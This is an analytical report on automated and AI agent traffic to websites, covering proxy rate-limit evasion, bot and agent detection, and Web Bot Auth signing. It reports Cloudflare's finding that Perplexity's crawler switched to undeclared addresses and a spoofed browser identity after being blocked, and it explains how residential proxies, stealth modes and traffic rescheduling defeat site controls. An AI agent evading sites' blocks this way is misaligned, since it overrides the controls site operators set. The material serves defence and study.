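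The evidence indicates that AI scraping brings money into the market and probably accounts for some of its growth, but nobody has shown that it makes up most of the traffic, and on Popa it probably doesn't. Settling the question would require data on bytes and revenue by type of customer from several large providers, including ones that vet their customers. Nearly everyone in this dispute is talking about programs that collect pages in bulk, which are a different and much larger kind of customer than an agent looking for a two-night stay in Lisbon.

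### How much agent traffic is there?

The most detailed figures are from HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection and a product for controlling agents. In *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), the company reports that traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew from almost nothing by 7,851% in 2025, or about eightyfold. It counted nearly 4.5 million requests from agents in August 2025. In December, agents still produced only 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic it saw, compared with 74% for training crawlers and 24% for scrapers that fetch current information for AI products.

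Growth has been less steady in 2026. Agent traffic fell by 4.3% in May, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing* (2026), and rose by 27% in August to a new high, according to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026). About 80% of the August activity was on product and search pages, and only 2.1% was on checkout and payment pages.

These percentages are easy to confuse with a much larger one. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) announces that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold" because more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but that share includes search crawlers, scrapers and every other automated program.

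Most of the agents HUMAN Security recognises run on users' own machines. In August 2026, Perplexity's Comet produced 40.7% of agent traffic and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome another 22%. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) points out that Comet's use of home IP addresses can confuse the companies that filter traffic for websites. A site could easily attribute a surge of agents on home connections to residential proxies when the cause was visitors installing a new browser.

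These figures can't serve as a rough guide to hidden agent traffic. HUMAN Security identifies agents from their behaviour, their User-Agent strings and, in some cases, arrangements with the companies that publish them, so it can count some agents that don't announce themselves. But an agent that sends Chrome's User-Agent through a stranger's television, and behaves enough like a person, is counted as human. HUMAN Security also found that a significant portion of requests presented as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity came from somewhere else, so the figures can also overstate agent traffic.

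Hidden agent traffic may not rise and fall with visible agent traffic. HUMAN Security's customers blocked a record 21.9% of agent traffic in August 2026. If some of the blocked operators responded by hiding their traffic, hidden traffic would rise as visible traffic fell.

Akamai, which sells defences against scrapers, thinks that demand shifts towards evasive scrapers when sites block AI bots. Emmons (2025), in *AI Pulse*, reports that evasive scrapers generated nearly three times as much traffic on Akamai's network as AI bots did, but the example he gives doesn't demonstrate the shift. A media business began slowing AI training crawlers in July 2025, and their traffic dropped and then faded away. Emmons takes this to mean that the crawlers did not immediately turn to evasion. But a chart of recognisable AI bots would look the same if some had returned in disguise. Detecting their return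 would require a page that only the suspected crawler has any reason to visit.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still get at their content after they had blocked both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare tested this in 2025 by buying several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that it had not made discoverable. It gave each domain a robots.txt file telling all automated visitors to stay away, and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared bots. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains, Perplexity answered with details of their content.

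Cloudflare reports that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another visitor arrived with the User-Agent of Chrome on a Mac. It used IP addresses that were not on Perplexity's published list, and it switched addresses and networks when blocked. Cloudflare fingerprinted this visitor to look for the same software elsewhere. It attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains to the undeclared visitor, compared with 20 to 25 million a day from Perplexity-User.

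Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read the rule in robots.txt that disallowed it and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the rule and showed a block page instead, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no other visitor came in its place.

Perplexity replied in its post *Agents or Bots?* (2025), and in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* the company says Cloudflare confused it with somebody else. By its account, the 3 to 6 million daily requests were unrelated traffic from Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers, and Perplexity sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. It also said that its traffic came from users' questions and wasn't stealth crawling.

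This objection to the larger number is reasonable because many companies rent browsers from Browserbase, and a fingerprint that identifies the software might not distinguish their visits. Cloudflare says it used machine learning and network signals, but it did not publish enough for outsiders to check whether it had separated Perplexity from Browserbase's other customers.

The objection is much weaker against the test itself. Somebody fetched pages from domains that hardly anyone knew existed, and Perplexity then described those pages to Cloudflare. Even if Perplexity is right about the millions of other requests, 45,000 a day could easily include a few visits to the test sites. The point about users' questions is relevant to robots.txt, which several companies say need not apply to a fetch that a user asked for, but it is a weaker excuse for getting around a firewall that had already blocked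 the declared visitor. Cloudflare has a stake in the answer, since it sells bot blocking and was testing a system for charging AI crawlers, but the comparison with ChatGPT makes it harder to dismiss the result as an artefact of the test.

Cloudflare showed that Perplexity used undeclared addresses on several networks, but did not say that any of them belonged to a household. They could also have belonged to servers rented from several hosting companies, so the evidence does not show that Perplexity used residential proxies. Perplexity specifically denied to iTnews that it uses Olostep or Mellowtel, though this does not rule out other suppliers.

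Rented browsers have since become more common among agents. HUMAN Security reports that Browserbase's share of agent traffic reached 2.8% in June 2026, after its traffic quadrupled in a month, but was back to 2% by August. TollBit (2025) calls agents on such services "masked web agents" because they typically present themselves as a standard browser and publishers can't tell them from people. A developer can also put a residential proxy in front of a rented browser, which hides the address that would have led the site back to the browser firm. HUMAN Security breaks its figures down by agent, industry and type of page, so they don't show how many developers do this.

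## What happens to rate limits and blocks when addresses change?

A residential proxy hides the address of a rented browser. It also gets the browser past most of the limits a site places on any one visitor, because sites commonly count visitors by address.

GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* describes a simple limit of this kind. GitHub, which hosts software code, lets programs request public data without logging in, but allows only 60 such requests an hour from each IP address. A server can enforce this limit by keeping a count for each address. It adds one for every request, refuses further requests once the count reaches 60, and resets the count to zero when the hour is up.

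### How many addresses does a million pages take?

The server counts each address separately, so a visitor with several addresses gets the full allowance for each of them. The most it can obtain is:

requests = limit per hour × hours × addresses

Under a limit of 60 requests an hour, one address can fetch 1,440 pages a day, assuming one request per page. Fetching a million pages in a day would therefore take about 695 addresses, or about 0.6% of the 117,224 that Silent Push counted over 72 hours in one fairly small commercial pool.

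The site can lower its limit, but the number of addresses needed only rises in proportion:

| Limit per address | Pages per address per day | Addresses for a million pages in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 600 an hour | 14,400 | 70 |
| 60 an hour | 1,440 | 695 |
| 6 an hour | 144 | 6,945 |
| 1 an hour | 24 | 41,667 |

Limiting each address to one page an hour would make most websites useless to people, but the scraper would still need less than half of 1% of IPIDEA's pool. GreyNoise reported that the pool had 9 to 11 million active proxies a day before Google disrupted it.

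The figure of 695 unrealistically assumes that every address stays available all day. Mi and colleagues found that most addresses relayed traffic for less than 15 minutes, but an address can use up its hourly allowance in 15 minutes. If the scraper uses each address in only one hour of the day, it needs 1,000,000 ÷ 60, or about 16,667 addresses, which is still less than 0.2% of IPIDEA's daily pool.

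Heise's *OpenStreetMap is concerned* reports that Grant Slater, a developer of the free, volunteer-edited map, used to see one or a few addresses making more than 10,000 requests. More recently, he saw 100,000 addresses take part in coordinated scraping in one week, each making a few requests. Even a limit of one request per address per hour would have allowed them 2.4 million requests a day in total.

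The wiki of OpenWrt, a project that makes free software for routers, had similar trouble in April 2025. Jonglez (*Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, 2025) described requests from a huge number of home addresses, mostly in Brazil, and called them "extremely difficult to rate-limit or block". Jonglez was "pretty certain" that AI companies were paying for the proxies, but gave no direct evidence.

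### Why lists of bad addresses go stale

Many sites also block addresses that someone else has already identified as sources of abuse. Security companies distribute lists of these addresses, called reputation feeds. A feed is only useful if the abuser is still using the address when the site receives the list.

GreyNoise argues in *The Invisible Army* that residential proxies change addresses too quickly for address-based rate limits and blocks to work. Between 29 November 2025 and 27 February 2026, its sensors in more than 80 countries recorded 4.02 billion sessions from 5.72 million addresses. The sensors receive unsolicited traffic, such as scans for weak points, and GreyNoise excluded known harmless scanners and traffic whose source address the sender could have faked. It reports that the median home address appeared in one session and the average one in fewer than three, that about 78%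 appeared at most twice, and that 89.7% vanished within a month.

These numbers don't fit together if they all describe the full 4 billion sessions. Home connections, with 39% of addresses and 22% of sessions, would then account for about 880 million sessions from 2.2 million addresses, or roughly 400 per address. The low averages probably come from a sample of 30,000 sessions that GreyNoise classified with IPinfo's data. A random sample that small would include most addresses only once or twice, even if they had been active all winter.

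GreyNoise says that 78% of the addresses are "invisible to reputation feeds", but it infers this from how rarely it saw them rather than by looking them up in the feeds. Also, when it checked its labels against data from Censys, a company that scans the internet, 38% of the supposed home connections turned out to be misclassified servers or scanners. GreyNoise may well be right that the feeds lag behind, but its study is weak evidence of how far.

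IPinfo buys service from proxy companies and records the addresses its own requests come from. In *The Residential Proxy Problem*, Martins and Donnini analysed more than 170 million addresses that IPinfo collected this way over 90 days. An address was visible for 4.56 days on average, and 60% appeared only once.

That average combines IPv4 addresses, which lasted 7.86 days, with IPv6 addresses, which lasted 1.29 days. IPv6 has so many addresses that a provider can assign a home a whole range, and a device can routinely change its address within that range. A site can count requests from the whole range or block it, so the IPv4 figure is the better guide to how long a block stays useful. Even that figure may be too low, since IPinfo only sees the addresses that a gateway gives it. Of the IPv4 addresses, 41% reappeared after 30 days.

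Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how quickly a blocklist of commercial residential proxies loses its value. The closest comparison is with Snowflake, a system in which volunteers' browsers relay traffic for people evading censorship. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) measured how many proxies a censor's address list still covers after the censor stops updating it. The list covered about 80% of the proxies seen the next day and about 65% after a week. Snowflake's volunteers may come and go differently from televisions in a proxy network, but the result suggests that a list made by continually probing a network can remain useful for days, although a feed based on complaints starts with much older information.

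In *How VPNs and Residential Proxies Are Used in Abuse*, Quandt and Martins give some idea of how far abuse databases lag behind changing addresses. They compared more than 94 million residential proxy addresses with AbuseIPDB, a database of abuse reports, and just over 6% met its threshold for active abuse. A site that relied on the database alone would let nearly all of the addresses in, although many of them may have done nothing that anyone would report.

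Blocking whole internet providers is a poor substitute. The home traffic in GreyNoise's study came from 683 providers, and none contributed more than 8%, according to Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses*. A site that blocked the largest source would lose all of that provider's customers but stop at most 8% of this traffic.

### Who else is behind the address?

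Blocking a single address can also shut out innocent people. Martins and Donnini describe an address that relays password attacks at 3 p.m. and carries its owner's Netflix stream by 6 p.m. It may well do both at once, since a home television can relay strangers' requests while the family browses on the same connection.

CGNAT makes the harm to bystanders worse. If 300 people share an address with a limit of 60 requests an hour, each can open one page every five hours on average. One exit node among them could use the whole allowance in a few minutes.

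Giotsas and Fayed tried to measure the harm on Cloudflare's network in 2025. Requests that come through CGNAT aren't labelled, so they first had to collect examples. They traced routes from more than 9,000 measuring devices around the world, looking for a range of addresses that internet providers reserve for CGNAT. They also searched the DNS names of IPv4 addresses for words such as "cgnat", and subscribed to VPNs to find their addresses. This gave them more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and close to 900,000 that weren't shared on a large scale.

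Using a 1% sample of Cloudflare's request logs, the researchers then trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. It relied mainly on variety, because hundreds of unrelated people use more kinds of software and visit more kinds of site than one household does. The classifier was right 98% of the time on addresses held back from training.

Giotsas and Fayed compared how sites treated CGNAT addresses and other addresses. Cloudflare's bot detection flagged an average of 7% of requests from each CGNAT address as likely automated, compared with 13.1% for other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's customers rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often, probably because many ordinary people sharing an address can together exceed a limit meant for one person. The comparison is between addresses, so it doesn't show how many people lost access, but limiting one CGNAT address could affect hundreds.

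The burden also varies by region. North American and European organisations received most of the large IPv4 address blocks decades ago, so providers elsewhere have fewer addresses for more customers. CGNAT is common in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and African addresses had the most browsers per address.

The usual workaround, a higher limit for shared addresses, helps the scraper too. If the limit goes from 60 to 600, a scraper whose exit nodes are behind CGNAT needs only 70 addresses to fetch its million pages.

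People affected by such measures may never find out why. Müller Aguilar (2025) told a mailing list for network operators that for about a month, users on a network he helped run had been getting captchas, the puzzles sites use to screen out bots. Cloudflare classed more than 80% of the network's traffic as human in its statistics. He suspected the network's reputation was to blame but couldn't confirm it.

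### Thousands of users behind a few addresses

While a proxy gives one customer many addresses, cloud agents create the opposite problem, because their operators send many users' requests from a few addresses. Stytch, which sells login and fraud-prevention software, found that OpenAI's Operator agent browsed from known Microsoft Azure data centres.

Suppose 5,000 people send agents to the hotel site through 20 such addresses. If the site allows 60 requests an hour per address, they share 1,200 requests an hour, or about one each every four hours. If one of the 5,000 starts testing stolen passwords and the site blocks all 20 addresses, the other 4,999 lose access too.

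According to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), when the company recognises an attack, its best response is often to block everything else from the same source. For an AI platform, that could mean blocking all its honest users. Browser fingerprints don't help much in telling one agent from another, because the agents run the same software on the same kind of machine.

An operator can avoid some of the confusion over addresses by signing its requests with Web Bot Auth, a set of draft internet standards. But the signature doesn't distinguish between the operator's users. In *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI tells sites to recognise the browser by a signature that names chatgpt.com, so a rule based on that signature allows or blocks everyone who uses the browser. At launch, the browser also couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments, so sites couldn't tell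 the browser's users apart by account or card.

OpenAI could presumably tell a site which requests came from the same user, but Cloudflare opposes using Web Bot Auth to identify individual users because of the risk to their privacy. It instead favours letting users prove they are within a quota without identifying themselves.

### What else can a site count by?

The formula for addresses also applies to accounts and any other identifier a site might count by. A limit is only as strong as the difficulty of getting another identifier.

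| Counted by | What the visitor reveals | How to get another | Who shares the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | A network and a rough location | Use another exit node | The household, everyone behind a CGNAT address, or a cloud agent's users |
| Session | That several requests came from one browser | Delete the cookie | Usually nobody |
| Account | Often an email address or phone number | Sign up again | Everyone and every program using the account |
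| Payment | A means of payment, often with a name | Pay again, perhaps with another card | Whoever uses the card or pass |
| Signature | The operator | Set up another signing identity | All the operator's users |

A session limit requires the least from visitors and is the easiest to evade. It works only when the visitor has a reason to keep the cookie, such as not wanting to lose a room that the site is holding for ten minutes.

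A generous account limit can still be useful. GitHub allows a logged-in user 5,000 requests an hour, so nine accounts could collect a million pages in a day, while the lower per-address limit would require 695 addresses. But GitHub can see which account made each request and can close that account without affecting other users. It also counts requests from apps that act on a user's behalf towards that user's personal limit, so a person who authorised five agents this way wouldn't get five allowances.

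Requiring payment makes each new allowance cost money. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft for the IETF, proposes that independent bodies vet bots and issue them credentials. One example it gives of a condition for getting a credential is a $100 payment. At that price, replacing the scraper's 695 addresses with 695 credentials would cost $69,500. Rescorla and Barnes warn that if registration is cheap and the checks are lax, a bot can obtain several credentials.

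A signature is most useful for limiting an operator that the site already knows and trusts. Anyone can create a signing key, so if a site gave every new signer a fresh allowance, an operator could get around its limit by changing keys, just as it can by changing addresses. A single limit for the whole operator is also crude, for a reason Rescorla and Barnes give when discussing their vetting bodies. Such a body may vouch for many bots, only a few of which visit a particular site. A limit large enough for all of them lets one bot take far more than its share, while a small limit lets one bot use up the allowance for the rest. Limiting each bot separately avoids this.

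Pages that don't require a login are the hardest to protect, because the site accepts unknown visitors and a scraper can always appear to be a new one. A hotel site could put its search page behind a login, as Lowe did with most of his site. The woman in Leeds already has an account, but someone comparing prices for the first time might go elsewhere, and search engines could no longer read the page.

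The site could instead cap the total number of searches it answers, whoever sends them. Changing addresses doesn't get around that limit, but a scraper with thousands of addresses could use up most of the total, and the woman in Leeds would have to wait like everyone else.

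## Can a site detect proxied traffic and undeclared agents?

The woman in Leeds would not have to wait if the hotel site could pick out the scraper's searches and refuse only those. The site can learn little from the addresses, so it would have to detect that a request had come through a relay or that software was making it.

Detecting proxied traffic and detecting undeclared agents are different tasks. A hotel employee who checks a rival's prices by hand through a residential proxy is using a relay but no agent, while an agent running in a person's own browser uses no relay. Neither kind of detection identifies the operator. A site might correctly work out that a search came from the open-source agent Browser Use through a television in Manchester, but it still wouldn't know who was running the agent, because anyone can download Browser Use.

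### Lists of exit nodes

The most direct way to find exit nodes is to become a proxy company's customer, send test requests through its network and record the addresses they arrive from, as IPinfo does. Prosopo, which sells bot protection, compiles a similar catalogue from networks it rents and probes, according to its *Residential proxy detection*. A site with access to such a catalogue can look up each visitor's address in it.

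Many proxy brands share exit nodes, so probing one network also turns up addresses that others use. But a feed can't cover a network that the detection company doesn't know about or can't buy from, and the company has to keep probing because home IP addresses change so often. A listing also describes the address and not the request, so it can't separate the agent's hotel search from one by the family in Manchester.

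For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six AI agents to their own test sites and looked up the visitors' addresses with IPLocate, a general reputation service. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern arrived from 35 and 34 different networks, respectively, but IPLocate labelled no more than 2% of either agent's addresses as hosting or as abusive. Fayolle and colleagues attribute this to residential proxies in the United States, which both companies advertise. At least two commercial agents evidently reach websites through other people's home internet connections, though a feed built specifically to list proxies might have identified more of their addresses.

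### Two round trips

A site can also examine the connection that carried the request. The television in Manchester can't answer the encrypted messages it relays, so the site's server can look for a relay by timing two replies:

1. To open a connection, the server sends a short message and the machine at the other end acknowledges it. The television does this itself. Suppose the reply takes 20 milliseconds.
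2. The server and the browser then set up encryption. Only the agent's browser can give the right answer, so the server's message has to go from the television to the gateway, on to the agent, and all the way back. Suppose this takes 190 milliseconds.

The first exchange uses a protocol called TCP, and the second uses one called TLS. The 170-millisecond difference is roughly the time the second exchange spends beyond the television. When the woman in Leeds searches from home, her laptop sends both replies, so the difference is close to zero.

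Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues tested this for 110 days in early 2022, in *BADPASS*. They rented 22 cloud servers on six continents, which sent requests to one another both directly and through four proxy companies: Bright Data, Oxylabs, Proxyrack and Smartproxy. Bright Data ended the researchers' subscription after two weeks. The test recorded 92.7 million connections, and 97% of the direct ones had a difference of 20 milliseconds or less. Treating anything above 50 milliseconds as proxied wrongly flagged 0.04% of direct connections and missed 1.93% of proxied ones. The method missed only 0.78% of proxied connections between the pairs of machines where the customer, the exit node and the site were most likely to be close together, which is where one might expect it to fail.

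Those results are excellent, but a real site would probably do worse. Chiapponi and colleagues chose the threshold by trying several on the same data they used to evaluate the method. Their direct visitors were servers in data centres, whereas the woman in Leeds may be using an old phone on poor Wi-Fi. A slow device takes longer to compute its encryption reply, which lengthens the second round trip but not the first. The method also misses most VPNs, because they pass the original TCP connection through without splitting it in two.

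Proxy companies may be able to evade detection based on round-trip times by rescheduling their own traffic. In a simulation in *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026), this reduced the share of relayed connections detected from 99% to 8%. Ali and colleagues therefore disagree with Chiapponi and colleagues, who argued that proxy companies couldn't escape by adding delays because they don't control the low-level settings of people's devices. Nobody has seen a proxy company use such evasion, perhaps because few networks block proxies aggressively enough to make it worthwhile. The simulation also tested detection by an internet provider, and Ali and colleagues only expect that a website would have similar trouble.

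Researchers looked for signs of relaying in 15 months of traffic from EarnApp, an app that turns a phone into a Bright Data exit node. An internet provider can detect relaying best because it sees both the phone's connection to the gateway and its connection to the website, and the flow of data in one follows the flow in the other. A model that compared the two had an F1 score of 99.6%, which fell only to 92% in a simulation where the proxy company rescheduled its traffic.

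The website sees only one of those connections. For this harder case, Ali and colleagues trained a classifier on the sizes, timing and other properties of the first 20 packets, the small units in which data travels. It caught 98% of relayed connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones. But that 0.2% is only about four errors in 2,000 direct connections, so the true rate could easily be double. All the direct traffic came from scripts browsing on an emulated phone, and all the relayed traffic came from one proxy company.

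### How many of the flagged requests are innocent?

Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter a lot because direct requests normally far outnumber proxied ones. Suppose 5% of the hotel site's requests come through proxies, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of direct requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 proxied ones and 1,900 of the 95,000 direct ones, so about 30% of the flagged requests are direct.

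If only 1% of requests are proxied, the detector flags 900 proxied requests and 1,980 direct ones. Now about 69% of the flagged requests are innocent, although the detector hasn't got any worse. In general:

innocent share = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + dp]

where p is the share of requests that are proxied, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of direct requests that it wrongly flags. The published error rates give these results:

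| Detector | Catches | False alarms | Innocent share if 5% are proxied | Innocent share if 1% are proxied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 2% | 30% | 69% |
| Ali and colleagues | 98% | 0.2% | 4% | 17% |
| Chiapponi and colleagues | 98% | 0.04% | 1% | 4% |

A false-alarm rate of 2% is a fair assumption. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classified traffic from three proxy companies, and Ali and colleagues put the study's false-alarm rate at 4%.

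The share of false alarms also depends on where a site uses the detector. On a login page under attack, where half the requests might be proxied, only about 2% of the requests flagged by the detector in the example would not be proxied. On an ordinary search page, where proxied requests are rarer, most of the requests it flagged would come from real customers.

The mistakes also don't fall evenly. Most customers would probably never have a false alarm, while somebody with a slow phone would have one nearly every time. If the mistakes were random, a customer who made 50 requests would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% rate. A site can limit the harm by responding to a flag with an extra check instead of a block. "Innocent" here means only that nobody relayed the request, so the correctly flagged requests include those from the hotel chain's employee looking up prices.

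### Recognising an agent

To detect software, a site can look at a visitor's connection fingerprint, browser fingerprint and behaviour. The connection fingerprint comes from the list of supported encryption methods that the visitor's software sends when it starts an encrypted connection. Different programs send different lists. The browser fingerprint comes from the browser's settings. Behaviour includes how the visitor types, scrolls, moves the pointer and pauses.

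Three academic teams published tests of these in May and June 2026. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 1,383 visits by themselves, older automation tools and six agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT agent and Skyvern. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students use a test website to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent six agents, 30 people and three ordinary crawlers through pages with small oddities, such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over its panel. Their agents were AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern and those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

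Each team trained a classifier to say which agent, if any, had made a visit. These are the F1 scores:

| Study | Connection | Browser | Behaviour | Everything together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.93 | Not tested | 0.99 |
| Wang and colleagues | Not tested | 0.82 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Kang and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.79 (request headers only) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sites can detect agents by their behaviour because agents don't use a page as people do. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, and those that typed left a few milliseconds between keys, while people were slower and far less regular.

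The near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. In all three studies the classifier had already seen other visits by the same agents, usually from the same machines. Fayolle and colleagues' human visitors were the researchers themselves, using two Linux laptops. Kang and colleagues had their volunteers use a researcher's laptop to protect their privacy, so a classifier could learn to recognise the laptop. They removed the features most likely to cause this, and the combined score stayed at 1.00 because of the behavioural features. Wang and colleagues' students used their own computers, which is better, but undergraduates aren't typical of a hotel's customers. None of the studies shows how often a classifier would mistake someone who uses a password manager or assistive software for an agent, and the calculation in the last section applies here too.

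A classifier may also have too little time to judge a visitor. Kang and colleagues' combined F1 was just over 0.60 after three requests. In Wang and colleagues' test, a classifier using behaviour alone took about three minutes to reach its full accuracy. The one-request visitors Lowe described would provide almost no behaviour to study.

Common defences do much worse than the classifiers. Fayolle and colleagues protected their test sites with robots.txt, User-Agent filters, two captchas, a computational puzzle and several of Cloudflare's free tools, separately and in combination. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past all of them when running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, and only Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot, failed to complete its tasks. Neither team tested the paid products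 that large sites buy.

Fayolle and colleagues found that the "stealth" modes of Crawl4AI and Browser Use often made these tools easier to detect, because the disguise contradicted other information the browser revealed. However, Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the detection company Resemble AI, calls disguised agents "nearly impossible to detect" with tools that rely on fingerprints, in an interview for *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (Zorz, 2026). Both views can be right if Ahmed is referring to better disguises. Researchers can only test the stealth modes they know about, and a site would record a perfectly disguised agent as a person.

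### New agents and new versions

A site that trains a classifier today will get traffic next month from agents that weren't in the training data. Wang and colleagues say their classifier isn't designed to identify unseen agents, and Kang and colleagues didn't test new agents or new versions of old ones.

To test detection on an unfamiliar task, Wang and colleagues trained on two of their three tasks and tested on the third. The F1 score using behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser fingerprints added, it stayed above 0.93, but those fingerprints came from the same machines as before.

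The best evidence on detecting unfamiliar agents comes from Lugoloobi and colleagues, whose classifier identifies the model behind an agent. They left each of their 14 models out of training in turn and measured how well the classifier could tell that the omitted model's sessions belonged to none of the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.60, and the best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.84. Seed-2-lite, the easiest model to identify when included in training, scored as low as 0.38 when left out because the classifier attributed its sessions to other models with high confidence.

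All the visitors in that test were agents, so it doesn't show whether a detector trained on old agents can tell a new one from a person, which is what a site would care about most. None of the four teams measured this. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the differences between agents and people may carry over to new agents, and that seems likely as long as agents' pointers jump. But agents' behavior can change. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT agent paste text into forms, while Kang and colleagues, using a newer model, saw OpenAI's agent enter text one character at a time. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but a rule based on pasting would have missed the newer agent.

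### An agent in the user's own browser

When the woman in Leeds asks an agent in her own browser to book the hotel, her address and cookies are the same as when she searches by hand. No proxy feed lists the address unless something in her home is also an exit node. Her laptop sends both timed replies, so the timing test correctly finds no relay. The connection fingerprint is typically that of her usual browser. In Fayolle and colleagues' data, address and connection were enough to separate all the cloud agents, but local agents overlapped with one another and with human visitors on those two signals.

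The remaining signals are the browser's settings and its behaviour. Fayolle and colleagues could still tell local agents apart by their browser fingerprints, partly from which permissions each browser had granted. But the permissions on the woman's laptop may reflect her own choices, and Wang and colleagues found that different agents on one computer can have identical fingerprints. Behaviour is the stronger signal, but the experiments made it unrealistically easy to read because each session came entirely from a person or entirely from an agent. The woman might compare hotels herself and then let the agent fill in the form, leaving a few seconds of unusual typing in an otherwise human visit.

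Companies have the same difficulty detecting agents used by their own staff. Ahmed told Zorz that when an employee connects an agent to work accounts, most logs show only "that person being very busy". He recommends checking records of which outside apps employees have authorised. A hotel site has no such records for its customers. It could compare each visit with the customer's past behaviour, but that would require a profile of how each customer types and scrolls.

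### What fingerprinting reveals about people

The privacy objection is mainly to that profile. A site doesn't yet know which visitors are agents, so it has to collect the same details from everyone, and those details can identify people too. A study by Crichton and colleagues, cited by Kang and colleagues, covered more than 150,000 users over two years and found that a person's browsing behaviour is highly distinctive and changes only slowly. By that study's measure, users lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new session. Deleting cookies doesn't protect them, because a fingerprint doesn't depend on anything the site has stored in the browser.

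Fingerprinting can also put an agent's user at risk. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a malicious site could identify the model and serve it a page designed to exploit that model's known weaknesses, while showing everyone else a normal page. It could also send an expensive model through needlessly confusing pages to run up the user's bill.

Defenders reply that sites have little choice, because agents identify themselves voluntarily and those that cause trouble are the least likely to do so. This is a good argument for some kind of detection, but it doesn't justify collecting every available signal. Another reply is that a site only needs to know what kind of visitor it has and can discard the details once it has decided. Wang and colleagues took similar precautions, such as scrambling their participants' addresses before storing them. But a university ethics board had reviewed their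 plans, whereas visitors to an ordinary website can't check what it keeps.

The more convincing reply is that some methods need much less information. Chiapponi and colleagues' test measures two delays and runs no code in the visitor's browser. It reveals roughly how far away the visitor is, which somebody using a proxy for safety might badly want to hide, but not how they type. Proof-of-work, which makes the browser solve a computational puzzle before it gets the page, requires no personal data, but it doesn't distinguish agents from people. Every agent Fayolle and colleagues tested got past it, because agents run real browsers that solve the puzzle as a customer's would.

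## How does a signed request show which operator sent it?

Detection is hard because a site has to infer what a visitor is from clues the visitor gives unintentionally. An operator that wants sites to recognise its agent can sign the agent's requests so that sites don't have to rely on those clues.

A digital signature depends on a pair of long numbers, called keys, that a computer generates together. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key and a message to compute a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if even one letter of the message changes, and there is no known practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key. A password would work badly because any site that received it could use it to impersonate the operator at other sites, unless the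 operator arranged a separate password with each of millions of sites.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026; latest version 1 September) sets out the main part of Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The paper builds on RFC 9421, an existing standard that defines how to sign a web request but leaves open which parts to sign and where a site should look for the public key.

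### From the key directory to the hotel site

Suppose the agent looking for two nights in Lisbon belongs to an invented company, AgentCo. With Web Bot Auth, the search goes like this:

1. AgentCo generates a pair of keys. It puts the public key in a key directory, a page at a fixed location on its own domain: `https://agentco.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
2. When the agent searches for a hotel, its software signs certain parts of the request. It then adds three lines, which name AgentCo's domain, list the signed parts and give the signature.
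3. The hotel site fetches the directory from the domain named in the request, finds the right key and checks the signature.
4. The site keeps a copy of the directory, so it can check AgentCo's later requests without fetching the directory again.

This works even if AgentCo and the hotel site have had no earlier contact. A company that filters the site's traffic can also check the signature on the site's behalf.

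The fetch in step 3 is somewhat risky for the site because a stranger has chosen the address. An attacker could name a machine inside the hotel company's own network, or a server that never stops sending data. Meunier and Major therefore recommend limiting the size and duration of the fetch and blocking private network addresses. They also distinguish a request that fails the check from one that the site couldn't check, because an outage of AgentCo's directory, for example, isn't evidence that the sender is an impostor.

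### One signed request

Here is what the agent might send, with the key identifier and the signature cut short:

```
GET /search?city=Lisbon&nights=2 HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agentco.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1794512527;
    expires=1794516127;
    keyid="h3Vw...";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mZ81...:
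```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The domain where AgentCo publishes its keys |
| `Signature-Input` | A list of the signed parts, in brackets, followed by four settings |
| `@authority` | The name of the site, here hotel.example |
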